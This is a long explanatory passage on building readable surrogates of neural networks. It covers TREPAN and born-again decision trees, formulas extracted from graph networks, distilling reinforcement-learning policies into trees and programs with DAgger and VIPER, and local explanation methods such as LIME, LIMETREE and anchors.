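Since each task has only two possible answers, these percentages also determine how many of the network's mistakes each tree repeats. If N and T are the accuracies of the network and the tree, and F is the fidelity, both models are wrong on (100 + F − N − T)/2 per cent of cases. For heart disease, both are wrong on 13.9% of cases and the network is wrong on 15.5%, so the tree repeats about nine in ten of the network's mistakes. For promoters, the figures are 3.75% and 9.4%, so the tree repeats only about four in ten. The promoter tree is more accurate than the heart disease tree, but it would be a poor guide to its network's mistakes.

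### Why queries help

C4.5 has less data to work with as it moves down a tree. With a tenth of the heart patients held back for testing, about 273 remain, and three even splits leave about 34 at each node. A split chosen from 34 patients may well reflect chance. TREPAN has at least 1,000 cases at every node.

The extra cases help because the network had generalised from the patient data better than C4.5 could, and querying the network let TREPAN copy it in detail. They add no new information about heart disease, since their labels come from a network trained on the same data. A close copy of a network that predicts worse than an ordinary tree will also predict worse. Craven chose tasks on which networks did better, so the results don't show how often extraction beats learning a tree directly from the data.

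For the thesis, Craven ran TREPAN on six tasks, now with 10,000 cases per test and up to 31 tests per tree. He then removed parts of the program to see what each contributed. Without queries, fidelity was clearly lower for heart disease, promoters and NETtalk, which involves predicting the stresses in English words. It hardly changed for voting or for protein coding, which already had plenty of examples.

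On the last task, diagnosing faults in telephone lines, removing the queries raised fidelity from 89.3% to over 95%. Craven's explanation is that TREPAN drew most of a telephone line's attributes separately, even though they depend on one another in known ways. A bank could have the same problem if its program invented 20-year-old applicants with 30 years in the job. The tree would then include tests that describe how the network treats impossible applicants. Sampling all possible inputs evenly, regardless of how common they are, worked even worse on the telephone task.

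When Craven had TREPAN grow the tree one whole level at a time, instead of expanding the highest-scoring node first, fidelity was about the same on all six tasks. The main benefit of the scoring rule was finer control over the size of the tree.

### Why the size limit matters

C4.5 eventually runs out of examples, but a program that can always query the network could keep adding tests almost indefinitely. The limit of 15 tests keeps the tree readable, but the tree leaves out any network behavior that 15 tests can't express.

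For NETtalk, fidelity kept rising as Craven let the trees grow, and at the limit of 31 tests the extracted trees were 83.9% accurate. An improved version of ID2-of-3, trained on the data alone, reached 85.3% with trees that averaged 137 tests. Craven attributes the extracted trees' lower accuracy largely to the limit. For promoters, however, larger trees barely helped. The networks gave significant weight to many of the 57 positions in the DNA sequence, and a decision tree is an awkward way to express a sum of many small influences.

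A tree within the limit can still be hard to follow. One of Craven's heart-disease trees first tests whether at least four of ten conditions hold, including that the patient is female, has no angina during exercise and has a normal resting electrocardiogram. If so, the tree predicts no heart disease. Writing out this one test as ordinary combinations of four conditions would take 155 combinations. The list also counts high blood sugar as evidence against heart disease, which a doctor would want to check. The tree alone doesn't show whether the network had learned this or the extraction introduced it.

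Low fidelity is less serious when the tree and the network disagree on cases where the network's output was close to the boundary between two answers. Craven also extracted a tree with only five tests from a network that predicted changes in the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. The tree matched the network's predicted direction on only about 80% of days. But most of the network's predictions were close to zero, and the tree matched the large ones better. In a simulation over 216 days, trading on the tree's predictions earned about as much as trading on the network's.

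Putting a formula in each leaf instead of a single answer can also raise fidelity without adding branches. The crane researchers' regression trees worked this way. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) compares four programs that build such trees as surrogates. Each leaf holds a weighted sum of the attributes, and the branches are meant to capture interactions between them. If a bank's network gave income more weight for self-employed applicants, the tree could split on employment and weight income differently on each side. Besides fidelity and size, Herbinger and colleagues measure stability, which is whether a program divides the cases the same way when its training data change slightly. An unstable program could give two analysts different explanations of the same network.

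### Exact copies of tree ensembles

Some opaque predictors, such as random forests, consist entirely of decision trees. A random forest trains many trees on varied samples of the data and combines their votes. The combined vote of hundreds of trees is too complex to follow, even though each tree is readable. According to *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023), the original aim of "born-again" trees was to find the single tree that best represents such a predictor for a given distribution of inputs. In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020), Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer set the stricter goal of finding the smallest tree that gives the same answer as the forest on every possible input.

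This is possible because every test in the forest compares one attribute with a fixed threshold. Together, the thresholds cut the space of inputs into boxes, and the forest gives the same answer everywhere inside a box. A single tree that separates the boxes with different answers is an exact copy. To find the shallowest one, the program works out the depth D needed for each region, meaning each rectangular block of boxes:

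D(region) is 0 if the forest gives the same answer throughout the region. Otherwise, D(region) is 1 plus the smallest value of max(D(left part), D(right part)) over all possible splits.

The program stores each result for reuse and skips splits that can't improve on the best one found so far. These shortcuts are necessary because ten attributes with five thresholds each give about 60 million boxes and 17 trillion regions. Vidal and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with its size. Even checking that a given tree matches the forest everywhere is NP-hard. But Vidal and Ferry point out that this doesn't make such problems hopeless in practice. They report that leading programs for one broad class of optimisation problems have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s, through better methods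 and hardware.

Vidal and colleagues tested their method on small forests of ten trees, each at most three questions deep. Finding the shallowest exact copy took 6.7 seconds on average. Finding the copy with the fewest leaves took nearly four minutes on average, and 23 minutes for the breast-cancer data. Running time rose exponentially with the number of attributes, but much more slowly with the number of trees.

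| Average number of leaves | Forest | Shallowest exact copy | Exact copy with fewest leaves | Shallowest copy after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61.1 | 2,279.4 | 890.1 | 35.9 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 46.7 | 119.9 | 37.1 | 31.2 |
| FICO (credit) | 47.3 | 71.3 | 39.2 | 15.8 |
| HTRU2 (pulsars) | 42.6 | 20.2 | 11.9 | 13.2 |
| Diabetes | 53.7 | 460.1 | 169.7 | 79.0 |
| Seeds | 55.7 | 450.9 | 214.6 | 21.5 |
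| Average | 51.2 | 567.0 | 227.1 | 32.8 |

The exact copy with the fewest leaves was smaller than the forest on three of the six data sets and several times larger on the other three. A tree with 890 leaves is too large for anyone to read, so a copy can match the forest on every input without giving a usable explanation.

Much of the exact tree's size comes from inputs that never occur. For example, the forest makes predictions for pregnant men, and an exact copy has to reproduce them. Vidal and colleagues therefore pruned every split that had no training examples on one of its sides, which cut the average number of leaves from 567 to 33. Average accuracy fell only from 80.4% to 80.3%, but the pruned tree was no longer guaranteed to match the forest on every input. On the diabetes data it was slightly more accurate than the forest, so the two must have disagreed on some test cases. Vidal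 and colleagues report each model's accuracy, but not how often their predictions differed.

For larger problems, Vidal and colleagues offer a faster method that keeps the guarantee but may not find the smallest tree. It took 0.28 seconds on average, and its trees were about a fifth larger. It also finished within a minute on a data set with more than 130,000 examples and 50 attributes. They consider exact copies typically unachievable for neural networks, which don't divide up the inputs so neatly.

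### Formulas from the parts of a network

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, without fixing its form in advance. A typical program combines constants and symbols such as +, × and exp at random, keeps the combinations that are both simple and accurate, then varies those and repeats the selection. The number of possible formulas rises rapidly with the number of variables, so the method fails on most data sets that need a neural network.

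Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, made the search manageable by fitting formulas to the parts of a network rather than the whole. They used graph networks, which suit systems of interacting objects. One part of the network takes two particles and produces a "message", a list of numbers describing how one affects the other. The network adds up the messages arriving at each particle, and another part turns the total into a prediction, such as the particle's acceleration. If each part could have any of a billion formulas, searching for both at once would involve 10¹⁸ combinations, while searching for them separately would involve only two billion formulas.

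Cranmer and colleagues first tested the method on simulated particles whose force laws they knew. An ordinary graph network, with messages of 100 numbers, predicted the motion, but the true forces explained less than 4% of the variation in its messages. When they restricted messages to two or three numbers, one for each dimension of space, the figure was at least 94% in all eight simulations for which they report it. Penalising the network for using many numbers worked almost perfectly in six of the simulations but failed in the two with electric charges.

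From one of the restricted networks, symbolic regression produced the message formula

(0.021Δx − 0.077Δy) m₂ / r³,

where Δx and Δy measure how far apart two particles are along two of the axes, r is the distance between them and m₂ is the mass of one of them. Dividing a separation by r³ gives a force that weakens with the square of the distance, which was the law in the simulation. The recovery did not always succeed, especially when the messages were not compact.

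The researchers then turned to a problem with no known formula. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos. The researchers trained a network to predict how much denser than average the matter around a halo is, based on the halo's mass and its neighbours. The data came from a simulation with 215,854 halos. The extracted formula adds up the influence of the neighbours, giving more weight to heavy and nearby ones, and then adjusts the total for the halo's own mass. Its average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula the researchers had designed by hand.

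To see how well the formula would extrapolate, Cranmer and colleagues repeated the whole procedure without the densest 20% of halos and obtained a formula of the same form. They then tested this formula and the network on the omitted halos.

| Average error | Halos used for training | Denser halos left out |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Extracted formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

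The network was more accurate than the formula on the kind of halo it had learned from, but the network's error more than doubled on denser halos, while the formula's rose by only a tenth. This is a single test in one simulation, though a demanding one, and it raises the question of why anyone would keep the network once they had the formula.

The formula was less successful as an explanation of the network. It was more accurate than the network on the denser halos, but the two errors imply that their predictions differ there by at least 0.05 on average, which is more than half of the formula's own error. Part of the difference arises because Cranmer and colleagues took the formula's form from the network but fitted its constants to the simulated halos rather than to the network's predictions.

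### Networks designed for extraction

Cranmer and colleagues succeeded partly because they had designed the network with extraction in mind, and several recent methods go further in tailoring networks for extraction. *Bern2Edge*, which is meant for small devices, trains networks whose units have adjustable response curves, and derives the conditions of its rules from the shapes of the learned curves. *NEUROLOGIC* instead is intended to combine the speed of pedagogical methods with the closer match to the network's internals that decompositional methods offer, on deep networks of modern size.

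*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) goes furthest, using networks that can be read directly as logical formulas. In Łukasiewicz logic, statements can be partly true, with values from 0 to 1, and "A and B" has the value A + B − 1, or 0 if that is negative. A unit computes exactly this if it adds its two inputs, subtracts 1 and replaces any negative result with 0. When every unit matches a logical formula in this way, the extracted formula computes exactly what the network does. When some units don't, the method approximates them and measures how far the result departs from the network. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* describes extraction from ordinary networks, by contrast, as leaving an "irreducible fidelity gap".

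A bank could not apply this method to an ordinary network it already uses. It would have to train a new network of the special kind, and the formula would then be the predictor itself rather than a surrogate for it.

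## How is a neural controller turned into readable rules?

A neural network that drives a car or balances a pole reads the state of the system at every step and chooses an action, which helps determine the next state. A surrogate's mistake at one step can therefore affect the next, which doesn't happen when a bank's network judges each loan application separately. Researchers call such a controller a policy and usually train it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts the network to favour those that earn more reward, such as a point for every step the pole stays up.

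The simplest way to get a readable surrogate is to record the states the network encounters and the actions it takes, then train a decision tree on that record, much as researchers have trained programs to imitate human pilots. But if the tree controls the system, one small mistake can lead to a state that isn't in the record. The tree has no example to imitate there, so it is likely to make more mistakes and drift further from the recorded states.

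### How errors accumulate

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a surrogate that errs on a fraction ε of the states the network visits can average as many as T²ε mistakes in a run of T steps. Suppose a tree differs from the network on one in a thousand of these states and has to act for 100 steps. If its mistakes didn't affect later steps, the tree would average one mistake every ten runs. But a single mistake can make later actions wrong too, so the tree could average as many as ten mistakes per run. Doubling the length of the run doubles the average without such knock-on mistakes and quadruples the worst case.

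High fidelity on the states a network visits is therefore weak evidence that a surrogate can replace the network. *Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark* (2026) describes policies that learned to schedule power plants purely by imitation. They reproduced 98.9% to 99.6% of their teachers' decisions, but left some demand unmet once they strayed from the teachers' schedules. The schedules from one policy, which imitated an optimisation program, cost 0.9% less than the program's own, but 253% more once penalties were included.

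More recent theoretical results are mixed. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that with a suitable measure of error during training, plain imitation need not get worse as runs get longer. Its main results assume that the imitator could in principle match the expert exactly, but a small tree generally can't match a network exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that for continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the run. But its main result concerns imitators whose outputs change smoothly, whereas a tree's outputs jump at each threshold.

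### Letting the surrogate act

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects examples from the states that the surrogate itself reaches. The program first records the neural policy's actions in the states it encounters and trains a surrogate on these examples. It then lets the surrogate control the system, records each state the surrogate reaches, and queries the neural policy for the action it would take there. It adds these state-action pairs to the earlier examples, trains a new surrogate on all of them, and repeats. At the end, it keeps the surrogate that performed best in validation.

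If a surrogate drifts to the edge of a racetrack, where the network never drives, the network's outputs there show how to steer back. Trainers had to supply such corrections to Bain and Sammut's autopilot by hand.

With DAgger, the surrogate loses at most about uTε in total reward over a run compared with the neural policy, where ε is now the error on states the surrogates reach. Here u is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the neural policy takes over straight afterwards. If the neural policy can recover within a few steps, u is small and the loss grows at most in proportion to the run length T. If one wrong action can ruin everything that follows, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

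In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) trained about 40,000 small policies to imitate neural networks. DAgger did better than plain imitation on simple control tasks and simulated robots. The small policies almost always matched the networks on the simple tasks, but on average did worse on the robots and Atari games.

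### How VIPER weights the states

DAgger treats all disagreements alike, although some matter much more than others. While a pole is upright, it hardly matters which way the cart moves next, but when the pole is about to fall, one wrong push ends the run. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, therefore weight each state by how much a wrong action would cost there. Their method, VIPER, gives state s the weight

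V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a).

Q(s, a) is the total reward expected from taking action a in state s and then following the network. V(s) is the total expected from following the network from state s onward. Suppose V is 100 in two states. If the worst push would reduce the expected total to 99 in the first state and 10 in the second, their weights are the differences from 100, which are 1 and 90.

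VIPER collects states and answers as DAgger does. Before training each tree, it draws a new sample from the collection so that the second state is 90 times as likely to appear as the first. This makes the tree more likely to use its limited number of questions on the critical states. VIPER uses the network's own estimates of Q if it produces them, and otherwise uses the logarithm of the probability the network gives each action.

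Bastani and colleagues construct a case in which VIPER's weighting reverses the ranking of two surrogates. An agent moves along a corridor, with a large reward just off the path near the left end and a slightly smaller one at the right end. The best policy goes left and steps off the path to collect the large reward. A surrogate that always goes left agrees with this policy everywhere except where it steps off, and earns nothing. A surrogate that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere but earns nearly the maximum. VIPER's weighting ranks the second surrogate higher because it is the better controller, even though it describes the policy far less accurately.

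### What the extracted trees achieved

On Atari Pong, VIPER produced a tree of 769 nodes that got a perfect score, as the network did. DAgger, which does not use VIPER's weights, needed 7,967 nodes. The network used images of the screen as input, while the tree used seven numbers extracted from them, such as the position of the ball.

A tree of 769 nodes is too large for a person to take in, but Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted trees for verification, which means proving mathematically how a controller will behave. For five states of the game, they calculated how far the state could change before the tree chose a different action. This took less than three seconds per state. A tool for verifying neural networks, applied to a network with the same seven inputs, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

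Bastani and colleagues also tested VIPER on a simplified Pong, in which a wall replaces the opponent. VIPER's tree had 31 nodes and played perfectly in tests. To prove that it never loses, they used a solver to check that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always gets back there within 40 steps. If it does, the same argument applies from the new position, and so on forever. The solver found a counterexample in which the ball started near the edge of the screen and the paddle swung back and forth and missed it. Adding one question at the top of the tree fixed this, as did making the paddle slightly longer, and the solver then proved that the controller never loses. The original network did not make this mistake, but Bastani and colleagues had no way of knowing whether it made others.

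On the pole-balancing task cart-pole, a tree with one question and two answers got a perfect score. The safety proof covers only the first ten steps and uses simplified physics. Bastani and colleagues also wanted to prove stability, meaning that the system returns to its goal after a small disturbance. Neither the network nor its tree was stable, so they extracted another tree from a conventional controller and proved that this tree was stable near the upright position. The tree for a simulated running robot needed 9,757 nodes and earned a reward of 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189.

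*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a person can trace the rules behind any single decision of a VIPER tree but can't work through the calculations of a deep tree. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) prunes extracted trees to try to make them more readable.

### Searching for short programs

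Programs can express some things more compactly than trees, such as arithmetic on the last few sensor readings. Verma, Murali and colleagues (*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, 2018) searched for short programs that drive a car in a racing simulator. They allowed only programs that switch between PID controllers, which are standard in control engineering. A PID controller adds up three weighted quantities: how far a reading is from its target, the sum of its recent errors, and how fast the reading is changing. The search had to find the weights and the conditions for switching.

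Trying to maximise the reward directly worked badly, because a small change to a program can change the reward erratically. Verma and colleagues therefore trained a neural policy first, then searched for a program that imitates it. In each round, the search generates variations on the current program and picks the one whose outputs are closest to the network's on a set of recorded situations. As in DAgger, the program also drives a lap, and the search adds the situations that arise to the set, along with the network's outputs for them. The search stops when the reward no longer improves.

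The resulting program for the accelerator reads only two of the 29 available sensors. Its target engine speed is 0.44 on the sensor's scale when the car is almost exactly on the centre line, and 0.40 otherwise. The programs took 62 seconds per lap on the easier of two tracks and 159 on the harder one, compared with 54 and 110 for the network. Without the network as a guide, the search found a program that took 127 seconds on the easier track and none that could finish the harder one. When the programs did not drive during the search, none of them could complete a lap on either track.

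The programs also steered more smoothly, and they finished on all four of the new tracks Verma and colleagues tried, while the networks crashed on every one. Much of this difference is probably due to the programs driving more slowly, as Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) suspected in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*. They trained new networks with a reward that put less weight on speed. Only 17 of the 45 networks learned to finish the track they trained on, but between 69% and 100% of those 17 also finished each new track.

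### Extracted trees and directly trained trees

If a readable policy is going to replace the network, researchers can also train it directly on the reward, with no network to imitate. This is difficult because reinforcement learning usually works by small adjustments, while a tree's output jumps when an input crosses a threshold. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) presents SYMPOL, a method that addresses this problem. The tree uses ordinary yes-or-no tests to choose an action, but the training program treats those tests as gradual when calculating how to adjust them. A neural network estimates the value of each state during training but never chooses an action.

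Marton and colleagues compared these trees with trees they extracted from networks using a version of DAgger. Higher rewards are better, even when they are negative.

| Average reward | Neural network | Tree trained directly | Extracted tree, depth 8 | Extracted tree, depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 500 | 476 | 446 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm) | −72 | −80 | −75 | −97 |
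| Lunar lander | 241 | −57 | −150 | −197 |
| Mountain car | 95 | 94 | 96 | 97 |
| Pendulum | −191 | −323 | −854 | −1,251 |
| Average number of nodes | – | 50.5 | 291.6 | 60.3 |

On three of the tasks, both kinds of readable policy scored as well as the network or only slightly worse. On the pendulum, the directly trained tree scored 132 points below the network, while the larger extracted tree scored 663 below it. Both kinds of tree did badly on the lunar lander. VIPER's weighting made little difference to extracted trees this small.

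Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, found no such clear advantage for direct training. They compared their direct-training method, DTPO, with VIPER on 17 tasks, limiting each tree to 16 leaves, and the better method varied from task to task. On the pendulum task, VIPER's tree scored −207 and DTPO's scored −628. Marton and colleagues found the opposite order, but Vos and Verwer used a simpler version of the task with only two actions. Extraction also depends on a good teacher. On one navigation task, VIPER's teacher and the tree extracted from it both scored 0, while DTPO's tree scored 49.

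Even when a neural controller performs well, a small tree may do better with a simple strategy of its own than with a rough copy of the controller's complicated one. *SPOT* (2025) describes an "imitation gap", in which the best readable policy behaves differently from the best opaque one. Small policies may also be unable to solve some tasks. None of those that Kohler and colleagues extracted could solve the Atari game Seaquest, in which 180 numbers describe each state.

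### Deploying the tree or reading it

An engineer who has extracted a good tree can use it to control the system in place of the network. The tree is then the predictor and its own explanation, even if it imitated the network only loosely. Its differences from the network matter only if they make it a worse controller, and the engineer can add more, as Bastani and colleagues did when they repaired their Pong tree.

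Marton and colleagues show how useful it can be to read the policy that is actually in control. They trained a tree to cross a small grid, avoiding lava, to a goal that was always in the same corner. The tree solved the task, but its rules showed that it only followed the wall, by keeping an empty square on its left, and avoided lava. It had no rule for finding the goal, which suggested that it would fail if the layout changed. It did get stuck when they moved the goal or the lava. They then trained a new tree with both in random positions, and it solved the varied versions. The neural networks failed in the same way as the first tree, but their weights did not reveal the problem beforehand.

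The engineer could instead keep the network in control and use the tree only to understand it. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) does this, using DAgger to turn an agent's policy into a surrogate tree. Because the tree isn't in control, its errors can't accumulate, and it needs to be faithful to the network on the states that the network visits. DAgger and VIPER are not ideal for this purpose. Many of DAgger's examples come from states that only the surrogate reaches, and a small tree may use up its questions on them. Those examples do help a reader who wants to know how the network would respond if something knocked it off course. VIPER gives little weight to states where the choice of action matters little, so its tree may match the network well at critical moments but poorly elsewhere.

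Proofs about the tree don't carry over to the network either. The network didn't have the flaw found in the Pong tree, and the proof that the repaired tree never loses doesn't establish whether the network can lose. Marton and colleagues argue that when extraction changes the behaviour this much, readers can't be sure they are interpreting the network's policy. For the pendulum, the larger extracted tree scored −854, while the network it was meant to explain scored −191.

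## Is it easier to explain one decision at a time?

A refused applicant usually wants to know what counted against their own application. That is easier to explain than how the bank's network treats everyone, because a local surrogate only has to match the predictor near one case. If the predictor's output changes smoothly, even a straight line can match it there, and halving the distance from the case typically cuts the line's error to about a quarter.

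### How LIME works

The best-known local method is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin designed it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) to work on any predictor that an analyst can query. One of their examples is a program that sorts posts from internet discussion groups into "atheism" and "Christianity".

To explain why the program labelled a post "atheism", LIME treats the post as a list of words, each of which can be present or absent, even if the program itself uses a less readable representation. LIME makes thousands of altered copies by deleting words at random, queries the program on each copy, and records the probability of "atheism". It then gives each copy z a weight that depends on its distance D from the original post x:

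π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The kernel width σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. A copy at a distance of σ/2 gets a weight of 0.78, while one at 2σ gets 0.02, so it hardly counts.

Finally, LIME fits a formula that adds up the coefficients of the words present. It first selects at most K words with Lasso, which pushes the coefficients of less useful words to zero, and then sets the remaining coefficients by weighted least squares. A positive coefficient means that copies containing the word tended to get a higher probability of "atheism".

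In symbols, LIME looks for the formula g that makes

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

as small as possible. The sum runs over all the copies, f(z) is the predictor's output for copy z, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. Here the penalty is zero for formulas with up to K words and infinite for longer ones. Vidal and Ferry's formula for global surrogates makes the same trade between imitation and simplicity, but LIME counts errors near the case more heavily.

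The program labelled 94% of the held-out posts correctly, but LIME's explanation showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME on classifiers that used at most ten words for any one product review, so they knew which words mattered. LIME found more than 90% of them. These classifiers were simple enough to read without LIME, so the result is weaker evidence about complicated networks.

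### The neighbourhood is part of the explanation

Suppose the bank's network scores applicants by subtracting a minimum income from their actual income, and refuses anyone whose score is negative. The minimum depends on how long the applicant has been in the job. In thousands of pounds, it is 40 + 2u − u³/4, where u is the number of years beyond five. The boundary between refusals and approvals is therefore a curve:

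| Years in job | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum income | £61,250 | £38,000 | £38,250 | £40,000 | £41,750 | £42,000 | £18,750 |

The network refuses an applicant who earns £38,000 and has been in the job for five years. To explain this, an analyst makes up applications with years in the job spread evenly within r years of the applicant's five, varies income independently, and fits a weighted sum to the network's scores. For simplicity, every application counts equally. The coefficient for each year in the job is then 0.15r² − 2.

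With r = 1, the coefficient is −1.85, so an extra year in the job appears to hurt the applicant as much as earning £1,850 less. With r = 5, it is +1.75, so an extra year appears to help as much as earning £1,750 more. Both results are correct. The minimum will rise by £1,750 if the applicant waits one year, but fall by £21,250 if the applicant waits five. Whether "Your time in the job counted against you" is true depends on the range of job lengths the analyst had in mind, so the explanation is incomplete without that range.

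*Understanding surrogate explanations* gives a similar example with a trained neural network that separates two crescents of points. The first feature's coefficient is positive in the widest neighbourhood and negative in the narrower ones. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) shows mathematically that LIME's coefficients can change sign as the kernel width changes, and that they all vanish when the width is very small. It recommends large widths for this reason. But a large enough width gives almost every sample the same weight, so the surrogate is hardly local any more.

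LIME draws its samples at random, so two runs can give different coefficients. *OptiLIME* (2020) found that narrowing the neighbourhood makes the surrogate fit the predictor better but makes its coefficients less stable. Some predictors, such as random forests, also give the same answer throughout a small enough neighbourhood, so a surrogate fitted there would suggest that no attribute matters.

The analyst also has to decide what counts as close. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls this a modelling assumption rather than a purely geometric choice. For instance, deleting one word from a sentence may reverse its meaning, while a complete rewording may preserve it. *LIME-LLM* (2026), a version of LIME for text, therefore averages similarity in wording with similarity in meaning.

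A neighbourhood can also mix cases that the predictor treats differently. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, consider a predictor that uses one pair of attributes when a switch attribute is negative and another pair when it is positive. LIME's altered copies of a case may change the sign of the switch attribute, which can make it hard to tell which pair mattered for the original case. Amoukou and Brunel instead group cases for which the same attributes are important and give every case in a group the same explanation.

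### Complexity, fidelity and coverage

The size of the neighbourhood determines the explanation's coverage, the range of cases it applies to. In the loan example, the formula for r = 1 typically misses the network's score by about £40, and the formula for r = 5 by about £4,700. To gain fidelity, the analyst can either narrow the coverage or keep it and use a more complex surrogate, such as a tree with a separate formula for each stretch of the curve. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) does the latter, replacing LIME's linear formula with a kind of tree that can follow a more complicated boundary.

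High fidelity in a tiny neighbourhood reveals little about the model. If the neighbourhood contains only the applicant's own case, countless formulas fit it perfectly, and none of them shows what would happen if the applicant's details changed. *Understanding surrogate explanations* therefore favours wider coverage when fidelity and complexity are equal. It also suggests fitting surrogates over a range of neighbourhood sizes and showing the user how the coefficients change, instead of searching for a single correct size. In one experiment, it fits 500 surrogates at each size, each to a new random sample, to distinguish real changes in the coefficients from random variation.

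### Testing surrogates on fresh queries

A surrogate may match the outputs it was fitted to and still predict others badly, so Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, tested local surrogates on new inputs. Burger trained a neural network to separate two crescents of points, then chose 50 locations where it gave the two classes nearly equal probability (between 0.49 and 0.51). For each location, Burger fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, to the network's outputs at 3,000 random points around it. The test used another 4,500 points.

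Burger measured each surrogate's mean squared error, and compared it with that of a reference that always gives the same probability, the network's average over the first 3,000 points:

skill = 1 − (surrogate's error) / (reference's error)

A skill of 1 means that the surrogate matches the network exactly, and 0 means that it does no better than the constant.

| Distance from the explained location | Share of test points | Mean squared error | Skill |
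|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.79 |
| All distances | 100% | 0.054 | 0.74 |

The surrogates were least accurate near the locations they were supposed to explain. At those exact locations, they missed the network's probability by 0.19 on average. These errors have little effect on the overall score because so few test points are nearby. The test was hard because Burger chose locations on the boundary and, unlike LIME, did not give nearby points extra weight.

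Burger also used LIME to explain a random forest's predictions for 250 people in US census data, and tested each person's surrogate on the 50 most similar records that the forest had not trained on. The mean squared error was 0.017 with LIME's own random samples and 0.006 with samples from the 150 most similar training records. The most important attribute differed between the two methods for 90% of the people. Testing on real records probably favoured the second method.

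When Burger shuffled each attribute separately among similar real records, the surrogate's error hardly changed, but the most important attribute changed for 20% of the people. Even drawing a new sample from the same records changed it for 8%. An applicant could therefore get different main reasons from two surrogates that predict the network's output about equally well.

### Removing the local error

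In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) require the surrogate's formula to give exactly the predictor's output for the case being explained. LIME has no such requirement, and in their experiments it systematically missed this output. The lack of this requirement sometimes lets LIME fit the rest of the neighbourhood better.

*LIMETREE* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) reproduces the predictor exactly on a whole set of altered inputs. It divides an image into segments and runs the network on every version that keeps some segments and blacks out the others. Eight segments give 2⁸ = 256 versions. A surrogate tree eight questions deep can have a separate leaf for each version, so it can store all the network's predictions. For a photograph of a dog with a tennis ball, the network's top prediction was "tennis ball", and the tree shows that it would be "golden retriever"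 if the ball were blacked out.

A full tree of this kind is a table of answers, and each extra segment doubles its size. Sokol and Flach argue that the size doesn't matter to someone who only looks up what would change the answer. Shallower trees can also work well. On one set of photographs, trees with two-thirds of the full depth had an average error of 0.006, compared with 0.037 for LIME. In a pilot study, eight people answered 25% more questions about a network correctly with LIMETREE than with LIME, but they all found the trees difficult to use.

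For tabular data such as loan applications, even the full tree isn't exact, because LIMETREE sorts numbers into ranges and the network's output can vary within a range. For images, the full tree is exact only for blacked-out versions of one photograph, so it doesn't show how the network would respond to a different photograph of the same dog.

### When the same reason applies again

A reader who has seen why the network refused one applicant may expect it to refuse a similar one for the same reason. LIME's coefficients don't show how similar the second applicant has to be for that reason to apply, as its inventors acknowledge in *Nothing Else Matters* (2016). *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) illustrates the problem with a program that judges whether a review is favourable. LIME gives "not" a positive coefficient in "This movie is not bad", which could lead a reader to expect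 "not" to help in a review that contains "not good".

In the same paper, they asked 26 students to predict a program's answers to new questions about an image, or to say that they didn't know. For one image, students who had seen no explanation made predictions on 40% of the questions and got 62% of those right. After one LIME explanation, they made predictions on 72% but got only 58% of those right. On the other three tasks, a LIME explanation did improve accuracy.

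Their alternative, called an anchor, is a rule that includes the conditions under which it applies. For the film review, the rule is that if "not" and "bad" both appear, the program will almost certainly classify the review as favourable. The method searches for a rule that holds for at least 95% of altered cases meeting its conditions, and gives priority to rules that cover more cases. In simulations with three data sets and three kinds of predictor, anchors gave the right prediction for 93% to nearly 100% of the cases they covered, whereas LIME's formulas, applied to every case, were right for 66% to 81%. But an average anchor covered only 1% to 29% of cases.

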